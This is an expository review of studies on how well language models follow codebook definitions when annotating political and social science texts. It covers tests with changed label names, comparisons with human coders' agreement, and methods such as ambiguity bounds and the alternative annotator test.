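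The design addresses several objections to earlier work. Asirvatham and colleagues use a large sample of datasets from real research because they think previous studies often picked especially good or bad examples. Where several people rated the same text, they check whether GPT's ratings differ from the human ratings more than the human ratings differ from one another.

Asirvatham and colleagues also test for contamination in two ways. If GPT relied on memorised labels, it should do badly on datasets published after its training ended, and very small models should do much worse than large ones because they have too little capacity to memorise obscure datasets. They report no sign that GPT relies on contamination. If that holds up, GPT-4's weak results on password-protected data probably had more to do with the tasks or the model than with the password protection.

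The researchers also test whether GPT relies on shortcuts, such as rating a speech as favourable to the environment just because the speaker sounds like a Democrat. They remove everything about the environment from the speech and have GPT rate it again. If the rating hardly changes, GPT must have inferred it from something else. They conclude that GPT generally bases its ratings on the relevant content.

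These results seem to conflict with GPT-4's failure rate of one in three, but both could be right. GABRIEL's users can choose GPT-5 models, which are newer and better. The two findings also use different standards. A model can fall within the range of human opinion on a task where people disagree widely and still be too inaccurate for a researcher who needs to find particular cases. A claim that is "generally" true of 1,000 tasks can also be false for many of them. OpenAI's interest is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the tests, particularly on codes with technical definitions, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

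An example from GABRIEL shows why the definition matters. To measure populism, a researcher can ask GPT, "How populist is the rhetoric in this speech?" The question doesn't define populism, so a speech that attacks corrupt politicians might get a high score from GPT and a "no" from the coders of the *Guardian* survey, who used a narrower definition.

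## Whether models follow the codebook's definitions

"Protest" raises the same problem as "populism". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, leaves out labour strikes, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events in the news, includes them. A language model has learned an everyday sense of "protest" from its training text, and that sense may well include strikes. If the model uses that sense under both codebooks, it will code strikes correctly for one and wrongly for the other, and its labels will look equally plausible in both.

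Halterman and Keith (2025), in *Codebook LLMs*, use this example to warn that a model may measure the general idea of protest instead of the concept a project has defined. This can happen when the prompt contains only the label names, or when the model makes little use of the definitions it gets. Researchers who paste a codebook into a prompt assume that the model will use it, which *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) describes as an implicit belief in this kind of work.

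### What counts as a protest

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares the definitions in four codebooks: those of CAMEO, the Crowd Counting Consortium, ACE (a programme for extracting information from text) and ACLED (a hand-coded dataset on violence and protest around the world).

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour strikes | Included | Excluded | Included | Not coded, for lack of resources |
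| Violence by protesters | Included | Excluded | Included, as "riot" | Included |
| Minimum size | "A large number" | Three people | None | None |
| Support for a policy | Not mentioned | Excluded | Coded as diplomatic cooperation | Coded as "rally" |

A report that "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" could therefore be coded as a protest in one dataset but not in another. Neither would be wrong, because each project chose a definition to suit its own research.

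People coding news reports for protests will usually soon ask whether strikes count, or how many people make a protest, and the researcher then has to write a rule. A model given only the question "Is this a protest?" returns a label without asking for clarification, which Halterman and Keith call "silent failure". They point out that the prompts in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* mostly left out definitions, so those tests often measured how well a model's default interpretation of a label matched the dataset's definition.

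A more accurate model can't make up for a rule missing from the codebook. Halterman and Keith showed this with simulated data in which peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome and violent ones sharply lowered it. One codebook excluded violent events, and the other didn't address violence. The researchers estimated the effect of protests from 10,000 model labels, using 1,000 human labels to correct for the model's mistakes. With the complete codebook, the estimates were right on average, and a more accurate model made them more precise. With the incomplete one, they were wrong however accurate the model was, because the human labels followed the same incomplete codebook. This result follows almost directly from the simulation's design, so it illustrates the problem without showing how often it occurs.

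### Seven tests of a model's use of the codebook

A model may ignore parts of a codebook even when the prompt includes all of it. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith checked for this in three real projects: BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, with 12 labels; the Crowd Counting Consortium's data, with 8 labels; and a collection of party manifestos, with 142 labels for policy positions.

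They rewrote each codebook in a standard format. Every label had a one-sentence definition, followed where necessary by clarifications of what to include and exclude, and by examples. They then gave the whole codebook to open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer.

Halterman and Keith devised seven tests and ran them with the Pakistan dataset. They ran the first four on Mistral-7B, the larger Mistral-NeMo-12B, Llama-8B and OLMo-7B. They then dropped OLMo because it did so badly, and Mistral-NeMo because its results didn't justify running a larger model. They ran the last three tests on only Mistral-7B and Llama-8B.

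| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid labels | Return only labels from the codebook | Good, except for OLMo |
| Definitions | Name the label that belongs to a definition copied from the codebook | Good, except for OLMo |
| Examples | Label the codebook's own examples correctly | Good, except for OLMo |
| Shuffled order | Give the same labels when the categories appear in another order | All four models changed some labels |
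| Added exclusion rule | Obey a new rule about when a category doesn't apply | Poor |
| Meaningless names | Code correctly when the labels are "LABEL_1", "LABEL_2" and so on | Worse than with the real names |
| Swapped names | Follow the definitions when each has another category's name | Worse than with the real names |

The answers to the first three tests are in the prompt, so a model can pass them by simple matching. Passing them shows that the model can find a passage in the codebook, but not that it can apply the passage to a new text.

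The exclusion test is more revealing. Halterman and Keith added a rule to the codebook, such as "This category does not apply if the document discusses elephants", and added a sentence like "We support elephants" to the document. They tested all four combinations of the rule and the sentence being present or absent. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both are present, and it passes only if it gets all four combinations right. The rule is artificial, but real codebooks contain many exclusions of the same form. In the Pakistan codebook, for instance, an event isn't a riot if one of the groups involved is a police force. A model that fails the exclusion test will probably miscode some clashes with the police too.

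The last two tests change the labels' names but keep their definitions. One replaces names such as "protest" with generic ones such as "LABEL_7". The other swaps the names, so the definition of a riot might appear under "assassination", and a model that follows the codebook should answer "assassination" for every riot. Both models did worse on these tests, so they were relying partly on what the names usually mean.

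Such a drop doesn't prove that a model ignores the definitions. A good label name carries useful information, so removing it makes the task harder for anyone. Swapping the names makes it harder still, and a person who had to label every riot "assassination" would also sometimes make mistakes. Halterman and Keith didn't give human coders the same tests, so the size of the drop is hard to judge.

They also removed parts of the codebook to see which ones mattered. On the Pakistan dataset, Mistral-7B scored 0.53 with the full codebook and 0.29 with only the label names. Adding definitions to the label names lowered the score to 0.20.

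This surprising result may be partly due to the format of the answers. Both short prompts lacked the closing reminder to answer with a label, and removing only that reminder from the full prompt lowered the score from 0.53 to 0.42. Without the reminder, definitions may have led the model to discuss the categories instead of choosing one. The full codebook still scored much better than either short prompt, so this result doesn't justify leaving definitions out.

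### Accuracy before and after training

Halterman and Keith measured accuracy with weighted F1, which averages F1 across labels in proportion to how common each label is. Unlike macro-F1, it depends mostly on the common labels. They set a target of 0.7 before starting.

| Weighted F1 | Violence in Pakistan | US protests | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest label | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
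| Best model with the codebook only | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Best model after fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

None of the models reached the target without fine-tuning. The 0.65 on US protests is the highest score in the second row but the least impressive, because always choosing the most common label would have scored 0.51. That baseline implies that about 65% of the reports had the same label, which left much less to gain from reading the codebook. With the consortium's original wording instead of the standard format, Llama-8B scored 0.48 and Mistral-7B 0.51, no better than the baseline.

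The new format raised those scores by 13 and 14 points but made little difference on the manifestos. Çelebi and Penczynski later found that the layout of a full codebook had little effect on GPT-5.4's coding, so such reformatting may be worthwhile mainly for small models.

The researchers also read samples of Mistral-7B's answers. Of 62 answers on manifestos, 45% broke the rules about labels, for example by giving several at once or inventing one, and another 29% had errors of meaning or reasoning. Much of the poor score on this task, which has 142 labels, may therefore come from failing to give a usable answer. On the Pakistan data, all 24 sampled answers were valid labels, but half had errors of meaning or reasoning.

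The model sometimes ignored a rule in its prompt. It labelled a sentence supporting education funding "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)", although the welfare category explicitly excluded education. In the protest data, it chose "rally" for an event that clearly met the definition of a demonstration, apparently because the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence.

Fine-tuning helped most on the Pakistan data, which had nearly 21,000 labelled texts. Training Mistral-7B took about seven hours on one graphics card, and most of the improvement seems to have come from the first tenth of the examples. Fine-tuning is therefore practical for a project with a few thousand labelled texts.

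A fine-tuned model may still not be using the codebook's definitions. Mishra and colleagues reassigned the definitions in three political codebooks to different labels and tested whether models followed the new pairings or the old ones. The models rarely followed the new ones. Fine-tuning strengthened the models' reliance on the old pairings and didn't reliably make them better at following definitions. A model trained on thousands of examples may code strikes exactly as one project wants, but if a researcher then edits the rule on strikes, the labels may not change without new labelled examples.

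### Formal and grand reasoning in the Supreme Court

Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, tested whether models could recognise two styles of reasoning about statutes that legal scholars distinguish, using paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions. In the "formal" style, a judge applies a rule mechanically and leaves consequences to the legislature. In the "grand" style, a judge asks which reading makes sense given social, political and economic conditions.

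Four advanced law students developed the codebook over a semester, coding paragraphs each week and discussing their disagreements. Their agreement improved after they got a decision chart that broke the choice into smaller questions, but alpha was still only 0.63. They labelled 2,748 paragraphs as formal, grand or neither. About two-thirds of the paragraphs were neither, often because they dealt with procedure or interpreted something other than a statute.

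Thalken and colleagues gave GPT-4 the students' definitions, their examples or the steps of their decision chart. They compared it with LEGAL-BERT, a small model already trained on legal texts, which they fine-tuned on the students' labels.

| | Published macro-F1 | Average of the three labels' F1 scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with definitions | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.45 | 0.48 |
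| GPT-4 with the decision chart | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The two columns should be identical by definition, but they differ for GPT-4. The most likely reason is that the scoring software treated answers in an unexpected form as extra labels, each with an F1 of zero. A few such answers would be enough to lower the average. The scores for the individual labels show that GPT-4 did clearly better than random guessing and about equally well with all three prompts, although its published average with the definitions is below the roughly 0.29 that guessing would score on these data.

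The main conclusion still holds, because GPT-4 was still far behind LEGAL-BERT. With the definitions, GPT-4 found 81% of the formal paragraphs, but only 23% of the paragraphs it labelled formal were correct. It may have applied the everyday sense of "formal", since nearly everything in a Supreme Court opinion sounds formal. It also recognised only 42% of the paragraphs that belonged to neither style.

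Thalken and colleagues deliberately used the students' materials and didn't search for better prompts, so GPT-4 could probably have done somewhat better. But the students had weeks of discussion that GPT-4 didn't have, and LEGAL-BERT could learn the results of those discussions from the students' labels. LEGAL-BERT's predictions for opinions since 1870 broadly matched the periods that legal historians describe, including a sharp rise in grand reasoning in 1937 and a return to formalism in the 1980s.

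### Comments on insecure code

Some models newer than GPT-4 have also done badly with specialised codes. In a study published in April 2026, Camporese and colleagues tested models on 263 comments by computer science students who had looked for security flaws in short pieces of software. The prompt contained definitions, examples and explanations of confusing cases, and the researchers scored only comments on which the human annotator and reviewer had agreed. The table gives each model's kappa with the human labels for nine yes-or-no codes.

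| What the comment contains | GPT-5 | Claude 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a variable or method | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Line number | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Relevant keywords | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| The specific vulnerability | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Anything about security | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| A possible attack | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
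| "I found no vulnerability" | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Uncertainty | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| An unclear answer | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The human kappas were between 0.93 and 0.98, but the reviewers checked another person's labels instead of coding the comments from scratch. Two people coding independently would almost certainly have agreed less.

Adding definitions to the code names raised kappa only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.42 averaged over the four models, and the increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding the other annotators' labels lowered kappa to 0.35, and explaining the confusing cases brought it back to 0.42.

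Many of the errors came from taking single words literally. GPT-5 treated every occurrence of "vulnerable" as a sign that a code applied. When one student wrote that there seemed to be no other vulnerable lines, DeepSeek marked the comment as describing the specific vulnerability. GPT-5 and Claude sometimes read "I would be inclined to think" as uncertainty, but the human annotators did not.

The way the models received the comments may explain some of this. Camporese and colleagues uploaded a spreadsheet to each company's chat service and asked the model to fill in the empty cells, so each model had to apply all nine codes to many comments at once. They had already excluded several models that returned the wrong number of rows. With one of the earlier prompts, GPT-5 marked every comment as naming a variable or method. GPT-5 can surely recognise a variable name, so its kappa of 0.00 on that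 code probably reflects trouble with filling in a spreadsheet more than trouble with understanding the definition. Another team gave GPT-5 a detailed rule for sorting uses of "consider", in batches of 100 lines, and it was right 99% of the time. Camporese and colleagues' study is a good reason not to code data by uploading a spreadsheet to a chatbot, but it doesn't show the best these models could do.

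### Better codebooks, but unstable labels

Codebooks can draw fine distinctions between related events. Under PLOVER, a successor to CAMEO with 15 main labels, an activist's announcement of a hunger strike against the security forces counts as a threat, and the strike itself counts as a protest. If the activist ends the strike after negotiations, the label is "yield", which counts as cooperation. Reports of all three events contain the words "hunger strike", so a coder has to know the codebook's rules to label them correctly.

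*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with three versions of this codebook: one with only the label names, one that added short definitions, and one that also added examples and rules for cases that coders often confuse. Average macro-F1 on the 15 labels rose from 0.46 to 0.57 and then to 0.63, and all four models did best with the fullest version. When the labels were merged into just cooperation and conflict, the added detail raised the score only from 0.89 to 0.91, so the everyday meaning of the label names was enough for that broad distinction.

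He and colleagues then repeated some of Halterman and Keith's tests on 312 of the texts. Reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21% of the labels, or about 66 per model, but accuracy barely moved, from 62% to 63%. Datasets labeled using the two orders could still lead to different findings if, for example, the new errors mostly concerned one country.

The tests with changed names produced a more interesting pattern:

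| Prompt | Accuracy with the real names | Weighted F1 with meaningless names | Weighted F1 with swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and short definitions | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Fullest codebook | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| One example per label, no definitions | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Accuracy and weighted F1 aren't quite the same measure, but the differences in results are large enough to compare. When the category names were meaningless, the models kept most of their performance with definitions but lost most of it with only examples, so they were getting information from the definitions. But when a name and its definition conflicted, they mostly failed to follow the definition. In one prompt, the definition of a threat appeared under the name "aid", and a model given the sentence "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree" still answered "threaten".

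The swapped-name scores look worse than they should because He and colleagues renamed the entries but left the old names in the general instructions and in some definitions. In the prompt, for example, sending peacekeepers still counted as aid, although "aid" was now the name for a different definition. Such contradictions would have confused a careful person too. The researchers acknowledge this and say the test can't separate the effect of familiar meanings from the effect of contradictory instructions.

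Their results on shuffled order don't have this problem, since no part of the prompt contradicted another. But all four models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and He and colleagues note that leading models may behave differently.

### Leading models on the Pakistan dataset

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested much stronger models on the Pakistan data as a check on their larger replication of 14 studies. They had mostly reconstructed the codebooks for the replication from published articles, but for the check they used codebooks written by other researchers. For the Pakistan data, they used Halterman and Keith's version, with all 12 labels.

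Thirteen models and the three researchers, all doctoral students, coded the same 100 texts. The researchers didn't discuss difficult cases, so that they had no more information than the models. Alpha with the original labels was 0.64 for GPT-5.5, 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, and an average of 0.46 for the researchers.

With 100 texts, each model's figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, but the gap between the models and the people is about twice that. Two other datasets gave less dramatic results:

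| Alpha with the original coders | Leading models | Original coders with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Party manifesto sentences, three categories | 0.44 (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.45 |
| Nostalgic language, yes or no | 0.54 (GPT-5.5), 0.57 (Gemma 3-27B) | 0.56 |

Weaker models didn't consistently reach these levels. The 13 models included Llama 3.1-8B, which Halterman and Keith had also used, so part of the difference between the two studies is that models have improved.

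The human score of 0.46 is a low standard for comparison, however, because the three coders had no practice or feedback and had to keep 12 labels in mind. Some of the disagreement may also come from the codebook or the original labels. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) had a Llama model and the newer Gemma-4-31B code texts from the same dataset, and both did worst on the category "other". Since both models used the same codebook and reference labels, the paper suggests that these may be the cause, rather than either model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could also have seen the texts and their labels in training, because Halterman and Keith released them together in 2025.

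### How a model can match the labels without following the rules

The strong results of Nakamura and colleagues don't contradict the failures in the tests with changed codebooks. Nakamura and colleagues kept the original names and definitions and measured whether the models reached the same labels as the original coders, whereas the other tests changed the codebook and measured whether the labels changed with it. A model can match the original coders and still fail to follow a changed codebook whenever the original codebook's meaning of a word is close to the ordinary one. Most assassinations in the Pakistan data, for example, presumably fit the ordinary meaning of the word.

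Suppose a project codes 1,000 news reports, of which 100 describe protests in the everyday sense. Twenty of these are strikes, which the codebook excludes. A model that applies the everyday sense instead of the codebook's definition will mark all 100, while a perfect coder will mark 80. They agree on 98% of the reports, with a kappa of 0.88. These scores would pass any usual standard, even though the model miscoded all 20 strikes and overstated the number of protests by a quarter. In a country where strikes make up half of all protests in the everyday sense, the same model would report twice as many protests as the codebook's definition allows.

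This doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 works this way. There is good evidence that large models do use definitions. For example, GPT-5.4 gained more than 30 points from a full codebook when it coded strategic reasoning, and it couldn't have worked out those categories from their names because they were numbered levels. Mamaev, Vergani and Wang (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, also found that labels depend on the definition in the prompt. But an alpha of 0.67 leaves disagreement on more than a quarter of the Pakistan texts, and we can't tell from the overall figure whether those are scattered mistakes or the cases that special rules were written to cover.

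Mamaev and colleagues offer a check that needs no human labels. The researcher has the model code the same texts under two definitions, and again under a paraphrase of one of them. If switching from a definition that includes strikes to one that excludes them changes 12% of the labels, and the paraphrase changes 3%, the model is responding to the content of the definition and not just to new wording. If both change 3%, the change in definition probably has no effect beyond that of new wording, unless the sample contains hardly any strikes.

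This shows that the labels change, but not whether the right ones do. Testing that requires people to code texts on which the codebook departs from everyday usage. A random sample of 200 texts from the imaginary project above would contain only about four reports of strikes, too few to tell whether the model applies the rule. Fifty such reports, found with a keyword search, would be enough, and the test would take an afternoon.

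## When human coders disagree with each other

A test on fifty reports of strikes can be no more reliable than the labels people give them, and people often disagree. In the GPT-3 study of partisan stereotypes, the people coding personality traits hardly agreed. When a model's label differs from a person's, the model's score drops by the same amount whether the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text and the rule allow both labels.

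### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Some of the human labels in the Pakistan dataset are clearly inconsistent. *When F1 Is Not Enough* describes nearly identical reports of security forces destroying the houses or hideouts of suspected militants. The original coders labeled some of these as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on combatants. A model that consistently applied either rule would be scored as wrong on some of them.

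In other cases the codebook itself allows two labels. It defines an assassination as an attempt to kill a specific individual, but a clarification adds that the label applies when a body is found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. If a report states only that villagers found such a body beside a road, the clarification makes this an assassination, but "other" is also defensible because nothing in the report suggests that the killer was after this particular person. In the development sample, the Llama model labeled 30% of the "other" reports as assassinations.

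The researchers then rewrote the two entries. They now counted the discovery of a body as an assassination only if the report indicated that someone had singled out the victim, and they added positive conditions for "other". On texts they had set aside, F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. They point out that the rewrite makes the model better at reproducing the human labels but doesn't prove that the new rule is right.

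To find out why a model's labels differ from the human labels, researchers read five to ten of the affected texts alongside the codebook. If the rules clearly support the human label, the model made a mistake. If the rules support the model's label, or similar texts have different human labels, the human labels are at fault. If the rules conflict or leave something out, the codebook needs revising. Sometimes none of this settles the question, and an expert has to decide what the concept should cover.

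Training coders can hide gaps in a codebook. One codebook sorts statements about European Union summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or describes the outcome. After several rounds of training and revision, the original coders reached an alpha of 0.78. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. One clause classes statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as description, but another allows speakers to claim credit for future actions. The original team may have settled such cases in discussion without writing down how.

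### Fourteen studies coded again

Nakamura and colleagues compared models with people who had only the written rules. They took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 published political science studies, 13 of them from three leading journals. The concept from the fourteenth study was whether speeches at the United Nations presented climate change as a security threat. They added this study as a hard case because the models' training data probably contained little text about that concept.

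They drew 100 texts at random from each study. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), coded all 1,400 texts. The three researchers, all doctoral students, coded them too, without practice or discussion, as they had with the Pakistan data.

| Concept | Alpha, three people | Average agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes as a cost of climate action | 0.75 | 93% |
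| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Finance | 0.64 | 86% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 85% |
| Climate change as a security threat | 0.43 | 87% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72% |
| Dysfunction in Western countries | 0.39 | 89% |
| Allocation of public funds | 0.38 | 85% |
| Commercial issues in diplomacy | 0.37 | 90% |
| Advice on how to rule | 0.36 | 75% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
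| Enforcement of smoking bans | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

Some of the alphas are low because the label is rare. For commercial issues, the alpha was low even though two people agreed on 90% of the texts. For emotive rhetoric, though, they agreed on only 53%, about as often as two coin tosses would match. All the alphas are also imprecise, because each study used only 100 texts.

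The rule for emotive rhetoric was to look for emotionally charged words that evoke feelings or reactions. In one of the texts, a British minister praised a colleague's "distinguished record" of campaigning for her local hospital. The language is warm, but members of Parliament routinely talk this way, and the rule doesn't cover conventional courtesy.

Nakamura and colleagues split the studies into the seven with the highest human alphas and the seven with the lowest.

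| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people with each other | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha, models with people (all except Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Texts on which the three people were not unanimous | 135 of 700 | 260 of 700 |

On the less reliable tasks, every model except Mistral agreed with the human coders slightly or considerably more than the human coders agreed with each other. This can happen when a model makes fewer random mistakes than the people do. If each person misreads a different tenth of the texts, two people will disagree on a fifth of them, but a model that makes no mistakes will disagree with each person on only a tenth.

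The researchers conclude that models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as coders. This conclusion is reasonable for people given only a codebook, but it doesn't extend to trained teams. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their own agreement probably understates what a trained team would achieve. If training raised human alpha from 0.43 to 0.78 in these studies, as it may have done for the summit statements, a model at 0.50 would no longer look equivalent.

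The codebooks may also have favoured the models, because a language model drafted them. The researchers had GPT-5.5, which was also one of the 13 coders, draft the codebooks from the published articles and told it to limit each definition to ten words. They then checked and corrected the drafts. However, the strongest models did about as well in the rerun with codebooks that other researchers had written.

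### Disagreement on the same texts

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether models make mistakes that people don't. If so, the models would disagree with people on texts that people found easy. The researchers set aside one person at a time, checked whether the other two agreed about a text, and then measured how often the models matched the person set aside.

On the more reliable tasks, the 13 models matched the third coder on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed, and on 66% where they split. On the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. When two coders split on a yes-or-no question, the third always agrees with one of them, creating a two-to-one majority. The 66% therefore means that the models sided with the majority on about two-thirds of those texts.

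The models also disagreed more with each other on these texts. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. On the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three people agreed and 0.250 for the rest. An 11–2 split among 13 models would give 0.26.

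Nakamura and colleagues take these patterns as evidence that the texts and rules are ambiguous, but the patterns would look much the same if every text had one correct label and some texts were simply hard. In a hypothetical set of 100 texts, each with one correct label, 80 are so easy that every person and the model get them right. On the other 20, each person and the model independently have a 75% chance of being right. The model would then match the third person on about 95% of texts where the other two agreed, and on about 63% where they split, which is close to the real result.

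A text will also look clear if every coder mislabels it in the same way. Such shared errors are especially likely when a definition is only ten words long and coders have to fill in the rest from ordinary usage.

To see whether expertise would resolve the difficult cases, the researchers recruited five specialists with doctorates. Two coded 20 texts on climate security and three coded 20 on fiscal policy. Each set contained the 10 texts on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least.

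| Identical labels between pairs of coders | Models agreed most | Models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Two of the researchers | 93% | 60% |
| A specialist and a model | 90% | 56% |

The specialists disagreed as much as the researchers on the hard texts, so the researchers' lack of expertise probably isn't the main reason they disagreed. These figures are rough because each column covers only 20 texts. The specialists also had the same short codebooks, so we can't tell much from this result about how well they would have agreed after working on a codebook together.

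Disagreement between models can help researchers find gaps in a codebook. A researcher can code a small random sample by hand, fix the obvious gaps, and then have several models code more texts. People then review the texts on which the models disagree, since those are more likely than random ones to reveal further gaps.

Running one model repeatedly is a less dependable substitute. In ten runs at temperature 1, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that human coders disagreed on and 11% of the others. Two other models showed a similar but smaller difference, and the remaining four showed no clear one. Features of the text itself helped even less. Of the six that the researchers tested, including rare words and negation, only text length was significantly linked to human disagreement, and none was significantly linked to disagreement between models.

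### Crowd workers and a clearer codebook

The 165 crowd workers each coded 20 texts from one study, again split equally between texts on which the models agreed and texts on which they disagreed. At least ten workers coded each set. The workers also had more trouble with the texts on which the models disagreed, but they agreed less with the three researchers than the models did. Averaged over the 14 studies, alpha with the researchers was 0.20 for the crowd workers and 0.33 for the models. Both figures are low partly because half the texts were chosen for being difficult.

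The models were closer to the researchers than the crowd workers were in 11 of the 14 studies. One exception was the concept of Western dysfunction, where the crowd workers reached 0.43 and the models 0.22. Workers who had more education or followed political news more often did no better once the analysis controlled for task.

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether clearer rules would reduce disagreement. The texts were advice to American leaders during Cold War crises. The coder had to decide whether each was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters, though many mention both. The revised codebook had clearer definitions, more explicit rules for mixed cases, and two examples of each kind of text.

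Alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with them. But Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than before, perhaps because small models have trouble applying longer instructions.

The human coders' improvement may be partly due to practice. One of the three had written the new codebook, and all three had already coded these texts once. The crowd experiment is a better test because the researchers randomly assigned 10 workers to the old codebook and 12 to the new one. Both groups coded the same 20 texts. Alpha among the workers was 0.05 with the old codebook and 0.36 with the new one. Their agreement with the three researchers was 60% with the old codebook and 66% with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance.

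So at least some of the disagreement came from the rules, not from careless reading. It is unknown how much disagreement clearer rules would remove in the other 13 studies. The researchers chose a study whose human coders had agreed poorly, which left a lot of room for improvement.

### Bounds for texts without a single right label

Some texts will remain ambiguous however carefully researchers write the codebook. Forcing a label onto them makes the data look more certain than they are. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, first with every ambiguous text set to 0 ("no") and then with every one set to 1 ("yes"):

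lower bound = clear texts labelled yes / all texts

upper bound = (clear texts labelled yes + ambiguous texts) / all texts

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 1,000 speeches are emotive. If 300 are clearly emotive, 600 are clearly not and 100 could go either way, the answer lies between 30% and 40%. The width of this range equals the share of ambiguous texts.

Having people review every speech for ambiguity would defeat the purpose of using a model. The researcher can instead treat disagreement between models as a provisional sign of ambiguity, then correct the resulting estimate using a random sample that people review. Suppose the models disagree on 80 of the 1,000 speeches, or 8%. People review 200 speeches at random and judge 24 of them ambiguous, but the models disagreed on only 18 of those 200. Model disagreement therefore undercounts ambiguous speeches by 6 in 200, or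 3 percentage points, so the estimated share of ambiguous speeches is 8% + 3% = 11%, and the bounds will be 11 points apart.

Reporting bounds is more honest than reporting a single percentage, but the range can be too wide to be useful. In the 14-study replication, the three people disagreed on 395 of the 1,400 texts. If all of those counted as ambiguous, the bounds would be 28 points apart on average, and 37 on the less reliable tasks. Nakamura and colleagues accept that the bounds may be uninformative when ambiguity is widespread, and say that calculating them can't replace work on the codebook.

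The range also depends on which texts the reviewers mark as ambiguous. It can be too narrow if they miss an ambiguous text, while marking a clear text as ambiguous only widens it. The researchers therefore advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible. In their basic form, the bounds also assume that every label on a clear text is correct, so they do not account for an error that all the coders share.

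### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives researchers a yes-or-no answer on whether to use a model instead of another research assistant. At least three people must label the same sample, usually of 50 to 100 texts. The test then checks whether the model matches the group as well as a typical member does.

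The test compares the model with one person at a time. For each text, it counts how many of the other people agree with the model and how many agree with that person. For example, coders A, B and C might label 100 texts. Coder A and the model match B and C equally well on 80, coder A does better on 12, and the model does better on 8. Ties count for both, so coder A does at least as well as the model on 92 texts and the model does at least as well as coder A on 88.

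The model is 4 points behind, but Calderon and colleagues allow a margin because the model is cheaper and faster than a person. They suggest 20 points for experts, 15 for trained annotators such as students, and 10 for crowd workers. The model "wins" against a person if its shortfall is significantly smaller than the margin. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

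The choice of margin can decide the result. With the figures above, a model with the same performance would win against a student (p = 0.008) but not against a crowd worker (p = 0.09). Calderon and colleagues allow the largest shortfall against experts because experts are the most expensive to replace. That makes sense for budgeting, but it means a model can pass a test against experts without matching their quality. In their data, nearly every model passed nearly every test when the margin was above 30 points, and nearly every model failed when it was below 5.

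They tried the test on ten datasets, two of them with images, and used six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only four of the models could process images. The table gives the results for prompts without examples.

| Task | People | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 10 points | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd workers | 10 points | 5 of 6 |
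| Framing of articles on climate change | 4 trained annotators | 15 points | 5 of 6 |
| Relation between two associated words | 8 crowd workers | 10 points | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 20 points | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts for language models | 13 trained annotators | 15 points | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of news summaries | 3 experts | 20 points | 0 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 20 points | 0 of 6 |
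| Features of skin lesions (images) | 6 students | 15 points | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes (images) | 50 crowd workers | 10 points | 1 of 4 |

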